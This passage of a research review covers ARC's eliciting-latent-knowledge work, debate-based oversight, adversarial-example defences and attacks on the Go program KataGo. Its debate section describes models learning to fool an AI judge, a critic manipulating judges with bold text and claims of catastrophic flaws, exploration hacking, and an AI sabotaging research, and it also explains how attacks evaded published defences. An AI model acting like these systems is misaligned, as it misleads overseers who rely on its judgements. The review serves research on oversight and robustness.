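ARC needed even more assumptions to construct a counterexample to training reporters for a series of stronger predictors. This proposal resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system honest early in training will stay honest because each later change is small. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor gradually adopts a second way of predicting the world, and the reporter suddenly needs a whole new translation. The predictor might learn to translate between its two methods, which would make the reporter's job easier, so ARC also assumed that such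 learning wouldn't be worth the effort.

Needing many assumptions like these is a good sign by Demski's test, but it didn't affect whether a proposal had solved the problem under ARC's worst-case rules. The same small team also did most of the work of finding flaws, so the contest measured the search for proposals much better than the search for flaws.

### A limit on training by feedback

ARC had warned entrants that better data probably wouldn't be enough, and that a solution would have to look inside the AI. Four years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a version of this. They distinguish a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which is the answer the AI considers most likely. An answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if, for every possible answer *ŷ*,

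Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*)

Here *o* is what the AI observes, and Pr is the probability according to the AI's own model of the world. If the AI is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are also true. Rewarding correct answers therefore looks like a good way to teach honesty.

In their example, an AI labels computer programs as correct or faulty, and an engineer checks its labels. The engineer judges every training program correctly but would miss a subtle fault in some other program. An AI that gives its own best guess therefore earns the same reward throughout training as one that predicts the engineer's verdict. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce either one if the method doesn't favor some systems over others that perform equally well. The outcome is worse if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict,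 because every system that performs as well as possible then predicts the engineer's verdict.

This is the kind of counterexample Demski recommended, since it covers every scheme that judges an AI only by its behaviour. It shows that such schemes can't guarantee honesty, but not that honesty is unlikely. Real training methods tend to favour some solutions over others that score equally well, and an optimist can hope that they favour honest ones. The proof also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. ARC's hardest examples involve an AI whose concepts don't match ours, so the real problem could be harder in that respect than the one in the theorem.

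### From reporters to explanations

The Alignment Research Center's own next step, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, kept the diamond and the cameras but looked inside the predictor instead of relying on a reporter's answers. Researchers would find an explanation of why the predictor normally predicts that the camera will show the diamond, then flag any case in which the same prediction had a different cause. The explanations would be mathematical objects for computers to use, and people might not be able to read them.

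In 2025 a theorist who had left ARC published a list of obstacles to this plan. Language models often continue "Barack" with "Obama", and nothing inside the model explains this beyond the fact that the two words often occur together in its training data. An explanation of a model's behavior has to include some facts like that without explaining them. But if "the model behaves well in tests" could also go unexplained, researchers could never use the explanation to expose a model that was only pretending. The theorist saw no good way to decide which facts could go unexplained, and thought that ARC often put off its hardest questions until it had solved this problem. People at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, and the theorist gave it roughly zero.

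ARC replied in 2026 that it now drew a clearer distinction between facts about the outside world, which can come from data, and what the model computes, all of which needs an explanation. For example, researchers should be able to work out from a chess program's internals how much losing its queen reduces its chance of winning. The reply described this position as bolder and easier to prove wrong.

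By then the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a narrower goal. In 2025, according to *Competing with sampling*, it began trying to predict a neural network's behavior more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that this is possible in general. As *Low probability estimation* explains it, whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a "mechanistic" method should do at least as well. Such a method uses the system's structure and never relies on the assumption that unchecked cases resemble checked ones.

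In an example from ARC, each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 60. Sampling treats those numbers as representative of the rest, so its estimate is 60 divided by 1,000, or 0.06. A mechanistic method starts from a reason to expect the scores to cancel out and adjusts the estimate only for the numbers checked, so its estimate is 60 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. The true average is very close to zero.

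The same difference matters for an AI that behaves well in 1,000 tests. Sampling suggests that it will behave well elsewhere, but a deceptive system would exploit that assumption. A good mechanistic estimate could reveal a danger that never occurred in a test.

So far ARC has succeeded mainly with simple networks whose connections have random strengths. For these, it can follow a statistical summary of the inputs from layer to layer and estimate the average output with less computation than sampling would take. Trained networks also contain structure learned in training, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use that structure. According to ARC's 2026 account, continued failure here would be "a huge red flag".

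The Alignment Research Center has started another contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, for better estimates of random networks. Entrants can compare their estimates with the results of running a network many times, so the judges don't have to decide whether a failure story is plausible.

Some entrants in the first contest, in 2022, hoped to recognize a human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behaviour. ARC answered that the simulator could be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could detect the resemblance. The question has since changed, but concern about scrambling remains. ARC's 2026 plan is to watch a network's structure form during training, partly because a scrambled network might be impossible to analyse once it's finished.

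### Christiano's estimates

Christiano has given several probabilities since 2021, and they answer different questions.

| Year | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Researchers can find an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story | 25–50% |
| 2021 | ELK has a worst-case solution | about 50% |
| 2021 | Major progress on ELK within a year | 25% |
| 2026 | Existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman | 20–30% |
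| 2026 | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time | about 10% |

The first and last rows don't necessarily show a loss of confidence, because the first has no deadline, while the last is about whether ARC will finish before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If Christiano still thought there was a 40% chance that a solution could be found, and a one-in-four chance that ARC would then find it in time, the result would be 10%. The 20–30% figure is about whether the world will need a new approach. Even if existing methods could work, he thinks there's a good chance that developers will apply them badly.

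ARC's new plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a neural network does has an explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, a reduction he thinks few other projects can match.

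ARC's change of direction replaced the question instead of repairing a proposal, so it wasn't a patch. There is a good case for calling it progress, because the new question has clear successes and failures, and ARC chose it with the old breaks in mind. On ELK itself, though, the move has so far been a retreat. Random networks don't contain the deceptive structure that made ELK hard, and ARC has put off the part of the plan that would distinguish a diamond that is safe from one that only looks safe because the camera was hacked.

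When a team stops proposing reporters, it also stops publishing breaks for them. New objections then stop appearing even though nobody has solved the problem, and someone who counts objections could mistake this for convergence.

Christiano says that if the new plan fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. In 2021, ARC also hoped for a quick answer, but it later moved to a different question. If the new plan fails too, it will matter whether ARC can identify which of its two bets was wrong.

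## Training AI through debate

ARC changed its question when its proposals kept failing, but researchers working on debate, another proposal, kept theirs and used each failure to work out which assumptions their method needs.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI gave more true, useful information, and the winner earns a reward. After training, developers can use the AI's answers without holding a debate.

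The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether Bob is right about passports, rather than compare every possible holiday.

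Irving and colleagues also showed that, in theory, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to about a million (2²⁰), and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob says which half, Alice splits it again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check.

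In a first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing AIs chose the pixels.

### Arguments too large to check

Bob can win the argument about primes only if he knows which half is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that real debaters often don't know where the flaw is. They had people debate physics problems in front of judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. At first the researchers could repair the faults they found. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the researchers imposed a fixed structure on the debates. Some debaters used a word in one sense and later claimed to have meant another, so the researchers added cross-examination, in which an opponent questions a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later rounds. For human debaters,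 a teammate played the copy. The researchers also added rules for probabilities and for claims that depend on one another.

Barnes and Christiano had no repair for the *obfuscated argument*, a false argument so large that neither debater can find the error. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater could still claim that it has no factors below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without finding a factor, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would defeat a real debate, but they could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying.

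A small calculation shows why checking a step seldom helps. Suppose a dishonest debater splits a false claim into two, exactly one of which is false, and keeps splitting every claim in the same way until there are 1,024 steps. Only one step is false, and nobody knows where it is. A judge who checks one step will find the error about 0.1% of the time. If the judge began with even odds that the argument was sound, finding a correct step raises the probability only to

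0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1023/1024) ≈ 50.02%

The judge would have to check 512 steps for an even chance of finding the error.

Changing the burden of proof doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. If a debater has to point to an error to win, dishonest debaters can win with obfuscated arguments. If it's enough to say that there is probably an error somewhere, they can say that about any long honest argument. Some honest arguments in the physics debates already had about 30 steps when they were less than half written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure about a step to favour the honest side.

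Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only with arguments small enough to search for an error or robust enough to stay right despite a few errors. The later repairs made both categories precise.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dealt with arguments small enough to search. One debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other reads it and names a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the example above, the honest debater would read all 1,024 steps and point to the false one. A liar couldn't use the RSA trick, because a complete argument would have to rule out every possible factor separately.

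"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that if a person could verify an answer by carefully reading an argument of manageable length, a judge can verify it by checking a fixed number of steps, which doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The honest debater needs only a little more effort than it takes to produce the argument, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

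People don't always agree, so a more realistic version has the debater predict how people would judge each step. In one example, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because it estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a serious flaw in it. If the opponent disputes the estimate, the judge asks a number of people and compares their answers with it.

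This version also requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to these judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *K*. If the probabilities of people's answers change by at most some amount, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than *K* times that amount. If an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, a 0.1% chance of error in each gives a 63% chance that at least one is wrong, so *K* is large. The judge needs a number of human judgements proportional to *K*², and the method stops saving work when *K* approaches the square root of the number of steps. Even with *K* = 1, the formula in the published protocol gives a fixed but large number of judgements, roughly 20 million, although a cruder check would presumably be enough for a working system.

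A more basic problem is that an AI may be unable to write the argument out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI can become far too long to produce when every step has to make sense to a person. An expert's knowledge may also come from experience with many cases and have no step-by-step justification. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's report suggested that debaters write out their arguments in full. The reply was that this works but means giving up on judging much larger arguments.

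### Estimating where the error might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) brought back debates that explore only part of an argument and gave the two AIs different jobs. The *prover* answers the question and defends the answer, and the *estimator* assigns each claim a probability of being true.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that it is correct.
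2. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for these.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim. The prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities show that the old one was wrong in the direction the prover said, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
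5. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

The estimator doesn't have to find the error. Suppose the prover gives 10 subclaims, one of them false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that the whole argument fails. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover hides the error again in the next round, the estimate is wrong by about 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

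The theorem shows that an honest prover can earn at least a certain reward against any estimator, provided its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim it raises. For any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward close to a limit, which falls as the prover gives more wrong answers. This estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. Telling the truth is therefore the prover's best strategy against a good enough estimator.

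An argument is *stable* if small errors in its subclaims rarely change its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, a quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. The protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. It then gives up a correct answer but doesn't accept a false one.

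The theorem's bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³*^q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. With 10 subclaims that factor is about a billion, yet stability helps most when there are many subclaims. The assumptions must also hold on almost every question. For one version of the result to guarantee that a trained prover gives the right answer more than 95% of the time, stability can fail on only about one question in 400,000 if ρ is 4 and the argument is five levels deep. The proof also shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to find one, because the procedure that constructs it requires the true answers.

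The proof also needed a repair, because its original definition of stability made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error. The corrected version is dated July 2026, 13 months after the paper first appeared. A flaw can go uncorrected for a year even in a mathematical proof, but this one was in a single definition, and the team could show that the new definition worked.

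*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops efficient protocols in which a single AI proves its answer to the judge. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had used competing AIs because the best-known theorems about checking a single prover fail when the proof depends on human judgement.

### Does debate help the judge?

The theorems assume that the final judgement is reliable, so experiments have to establish how well real judges do. Many experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes earlier results, in which debate often beat consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, because they could quote the evidence. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge lacked skill more than information.

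Newer models have done better on such tasks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat consultancy in code, logic and mathematics, but only if the judge was already capable enough. In one successful pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. The capability gap between those two models is much smaller than the gap between a superhuman AI and a person.

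*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also found that the weakest judges had trouble with debate. It tested a method in which two AIs work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The method did 6.3% better than debate on average with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger ones. Weak judges may find it easier to check an agreement than to decide between two skilled opponents.

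People may be better judges than these results suggest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, using debates about 10 scientific and technological discoveries. People's judgements improved, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% in the same setting, though this drop could be due to chance. The difference matters because training requires far more judgements than people can make, so developers would use AI judges for most of them.

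The style of a debater's reasoning can also affect the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) isolates this effect by changing the style while keeping the debater's evidence and conclusion fixed. The theorems don't cover a judge who is swayed by style, unless the effect is small enough to count as a slight error in the probabilities.

### Training the debaters

Early attempts to train models to debate didn't make judges much more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report an improvement.

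Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a larger test at Google DeepMind. One model solved mathematics problems, and an AI judge decided whether each solution was correct. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge in every version tested. Its reward kept rising while its true accuracy peaked and then fell. When a second model criticized each solution, accuracy rose higher and then levelled off. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. For example, if those methods had reached 60% and 80% accuracy, debate would have reached about 69%.

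The critic then learned to manipulate the judge by using bold type and capital letters and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. In preliminary runs, this made the solver's accuracy collapse, so the researchers limited the length of the critic's visible replies. The instructions in the paper of the same name (2026) set the limit at 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit might keep the critic from explaining a subtle error. The patch addresses one symptom, and a more capable critic might still manipulate the judge within 150 words.

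*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tests the prover-estimator protocol, which the DeepMind experiment didn't use. Guan and Hou describe this as the protocol's first complete test with trained models. They used small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and questions about long passages of text. The models barely learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. The subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

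Guan and Hou argue that this result reveals a basic mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what a model can learn through ordinary training, but their evidence is too weak to show that. A model that can't break a claim into relevant parts can't play the game, and the largest model took four days for 120 rounds of training. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments. Still, the result shows that a theorem about the best strategy doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it.

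### What a safety case would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. This one, written mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is that the AI sabotages the research.

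Developers need to establish four claims about an AI trained through debate: training has taught it to play the debate game well, playing well means giving mostly correct answers, continued training keeps the error rate low during use, and the remaining errors can't do serious harm. The last claim limits where the argument applies. If the AI takes 1,000 actions and 1% are wrong, the developers have to assume that those 10 are the most harmful it could have chosen. That is acceptable only if sabotage would take many more than 10 wrong actions.

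Buhl and colleagues judge that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. One gap is that nobody yet has a reliable way to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. They also left the evidence for stability blank in their diagram of the argument. They noticed that prover-estimator debate no longer prevents a prover from defining a term differently in different subclaims, as cross-examination was meant to do. The July 2026 version includes questioning of a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate, but only in the last round.

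The table compares what each version of debate assumes about arguments.

| Version | Assumption | A case that violates it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Debaters can find any error | An error that takes too much computation to find | A false answer can win |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | The AI can write out every step for a person to check | Knowledge learned from many examples | The guarantee doesn't apply |
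| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | The prover can find a stable argument and answer all its subclaims | A proof in which every step is essential | The prover loses even if it is right |

This is real progress on obfuscated arguments. The original version assumed an AI with unlimited computing power, which doesn't exist. Developers can test the later assumptions by asking an AI to write out its argument, or by measuring how much conclusions change when some subclaims are wrong, at least on questions with known answers. The newest version also fails more safely. But no version can verify a long, fragile argument whose errors nobody can find, which Barnes and Christiano already thought was out of reach in 2020. How much this matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, and nobody has measured that.

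Since 2018, debate has depended on two other assumptions, that judges are reliable at the end of a debate and that training finds the honest strategy. The repairs did much less for these assumptions, which were the source of most of the trouble in the 2026 experiments. The repairs didn't create either problem, so they haven't simply moved the difficulty elsewhere, but much of the work would remain even if obfuscation were solved. Guan and Hou put a test with deliberately hidden errors last in their research plan because an estimator must first learn to give sensible probabilities for ordinary claims.

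## Defences against adversarial inputs

Most alignment proposals exist only on paper, so researchers have to argue about whether a particular failure would happen. In image recognition, they can instead take a classifier, a program that identifies what a picture shows, and measure how often a small change to the picture causes a mistake.

An *adversarial example* is an input that looks almost the same as an ordinary one but that the program gets wrong. For example, a person might still see a horse in a slightly altered photograph while the classifier reports a truck. If *f* is the classifier, *x* the original picture and *y* its correct label, a changed picture *x*′ is adversarial when

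‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*

The double bars stand for a measure of distance, and ε is the largest change the test allows. In the most common test, each colour value may change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of pictures it still labels correctly after an attack searches for a harmful change to each one. Researchers often use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and frogs.

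### Three rounds of retesting

After researchers showed in 2013 that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, others proposed many defences. Three studies retested published defences with *adaptive attacks*, which are designed using knowledge of the defence they target.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated all of them. Five gave no protection against an attack adapted to the detector, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. Some of the original tests had used weak attacks, or only handwritten digits, which turned out to be easier to protect than photographs. Most hadn't considered an attacker who knew about the detector. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial digits from an attack not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner took the detector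 into account, they succeeded every time, altering the digits only about 10% more than they would have needed to without it.

An obvious patch was to combine several defences. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested this and found that the combinations were not significantly stronger than their parts.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The inventors of each had claimed that it worked even against an attacker who knew everything about the classifier. Attacks usually rely on the gradient, which shows how each small change to a picture would affect the classifier's error. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, often unintentionally, so the inventors' own attacks failed and there seemed to be no adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues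 broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

The other two were forms of *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the classifier throughout its training and teach it the right answers. In symbols, they look for the settings θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

Here δ is a permitted change to the picture, *L* measures the classifier's error, and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner step searches for the most damaging change and the outer step corrects the classifier, so this is a break-and-patch cycle that a computer repeats millions of times. In the retest, the best-known version still labelled 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, which didn't contradict its inventors' claims.

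The share of new defences that their inventors had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. But when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested 13 defences from leading conferences for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), they broke all of them. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. Some inventors had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, and the inventors' attacks were often more complicated than necessary. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools. The inventors of 12 of the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the other didn't reply.

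These 13 defences weren't a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues chose ones that illustrated different ideas. But they chose them before they knew which would fail, and every one had passed peer review. So surviving its inventors' own tests, even adaptive ones, was very weak evidence that a defence would survive someone else's. One reason, as Athalye and colleagues point out, is that an attacker needs to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that there isn't one. People who hope their defence works may also stop looking for attacks too early.

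In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested a defence that combines a classifier's impressions of a picture at several resolutions. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% to 11%. The useless gradients that Athalye and colleagues had described in 2018 had again helped make a defence look stronger than it was. A bug in the first version of the retest allowed changes to the picture ten times larger than the rules permitted. The defence still failed when the bug was fixed, but the error shows that breaks need checking as well as defences.

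### Standard tests and public scores

Since 2020, the public leaderboard RobustBench has scored defences against the same four attacks, known collectively as AutoAttack. This stops researchers from choosing a weak attack to test their own defence. A fixed set can't replace an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence, so the organizers also invite outside tests.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 entries for the common CIFAR-10 test, all published between 2018 and 2024. The best entry correctly labels 75.28% of attacked pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the previous best score with a classifier trained on 300 million artificial pictures (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). *Auto-ART* (2026) lists scores for several earlier models.

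| Year | Robust accuracy of a leading model | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 47% | Athalye and colleagues |
| 2019 | 59.53% | RobustBench |
| 2020 | 65.87% | *Auto-ART* |
| 2021 | 66.10% | *Auto-ART* |
| 2023 | 71.07% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| 2024 | about 74% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| 2024 | 75.28% | Bunzel |

The first figure comes from a slightly different attack, but the others are comparable and show a gain of almost 16 percentage points in five years. The models Bunzel counted all use adversarial training, the approach that held up in 2018. This is about as close to convergence as the field has come, because researchers found which approach worked and then improved it while the test stayed the same.

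When Bunzel published the count in July 2026, the leaderboard had no entries from after 2024. That could mean progress has become too difficult or expensive, or just that researchers have moved on to other problems.

Bartoldson and colleagues give some reason to think that making classifiers robust to adversarial inputs is difficult. They measured how robustness grows with the size of the classifier and the amount and quality of its training data, and predicted that it will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as their best model needed. This would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips.

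They also showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their model. From this small study, they estimate that people would score only about 90% too, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. The test still counts the original label as correct, so a classifier that labelled every picture as people do would be marked wrong on about a tenth of all attacked pictures. If critics never run out of objections to a proposal, some of those objections may likewise come from a flaw in the standard they are using.

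Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. According to Bunzel's figures, the best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while the most robust one labels 93.6% correctly, making about 13 times as many errors.

A good score against one kind of change to an input doesn't guarantee a good score against another. *Auto-ART* tested ten leaderboard models against several kinds of change and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. Tests for some kinds of change are also less reliable. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced an attack that changes only a few pixels. It was significantly stronger than the standard set of attacks in 8 of 18 comparisons and about equal in 9. On CIFAR-10 it defeated 455 classifications that the standard set missed, but missed 263 that the standard set defeated.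 Published scores for this kind of change were therefore still too high.

### Proofs instead of tests

Passing a test shows only that an attack failed to find an error, so some researchers instead try to prove that no error exists within a certain distance of a picture. *Certified accuracy* is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists.

The most widely used technique is *randomized smoothing*. The developer makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. A small change to the picture barely alters the collection of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. In the standard version from 2019, no change smaller than

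*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here σ is the amount of noise, *p* is the proportion of copies that receive the winning label (or a cautious estimate of it), and Φ⁻¹ converts that proportion into a distance using the normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, a 90% majority guarantees a radius of about 0.32, and a 99% majority guarantees about 0.58. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognize. There's also a small chance that the guarantee is wrong, because the developer estimates *p* from a limited number of copies.

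The second technique proves that small enough changes to a picture cannot switch its label. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels by whether a score is positive or negative, and changing the picture by some distance changes the score by at most *K* times that distance. If the score is 2 and *K* is 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can switch the label. It is hard to prove that a small *K* holds. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, the simplest calculation multiplies these limits to get *K* = 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which guarantees a radius of only about 0.002, even if the score actually changes much less.

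*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building every layer so that it can't enlarge a difference. Most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, and making them bigger soon stopped helping. The *LipNeXt* classifiers were still improving with size at one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points.

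A cleverer attack can't undo these proofs, but they cover only small changes of a specified kind, and certified accuracy falls quickly as the permitted change grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists a 2020 method's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 69.8% for a total change of up to 0.5 across all colour values, 43.7% for up to 2 and 29.2% for up to 3.

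Proofs set a lower limit on a classifier's true robustness, and attacks set an upper one. When better proofs and attacks bring these limits closer together, researchers know more about the classifier even if it hasn't improved. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) studied a system that detects network intrusions and found that its tested robustness exceeded its certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from how the two numbers are calculated, because the tests counted only inputs that the system had classified correctly to begin with. The attacks used in the tests also weren't adaptive, so the tested figure may be too high.

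Alignment researchers rarely have a lower limit of this kind. The theorems about debate and shutdown come closest, but they depend on assumptions about judges or agents that nobody can yet check in a real system.

### A superhuman Go program

The board game Go is a good test of whether far more capable systems are harder to fool than image classifiers, which were never much better than people at recognizing pictures. The best Go programs easily beat every human professional, an attacker can only make legal moves, and training already consists of playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

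In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The first won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers patched this with a rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

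They then trained a second attacker against the patched program. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and captured the ring. This attacker won 95.7% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the technique from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help.

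KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the attacker had lost all 50 games against one version of the retrained program. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network, even when KataGo searched much further ahead.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In the second, an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Some people had suspected that the old design caused the blindness to rings.

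The table shows how often attackers beat each defended program. A visit is roughly one position that the program examines before choosing a move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs only 64 visits to be superhuman. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
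| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice from more positions (May 2024) | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
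| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from outside the series | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

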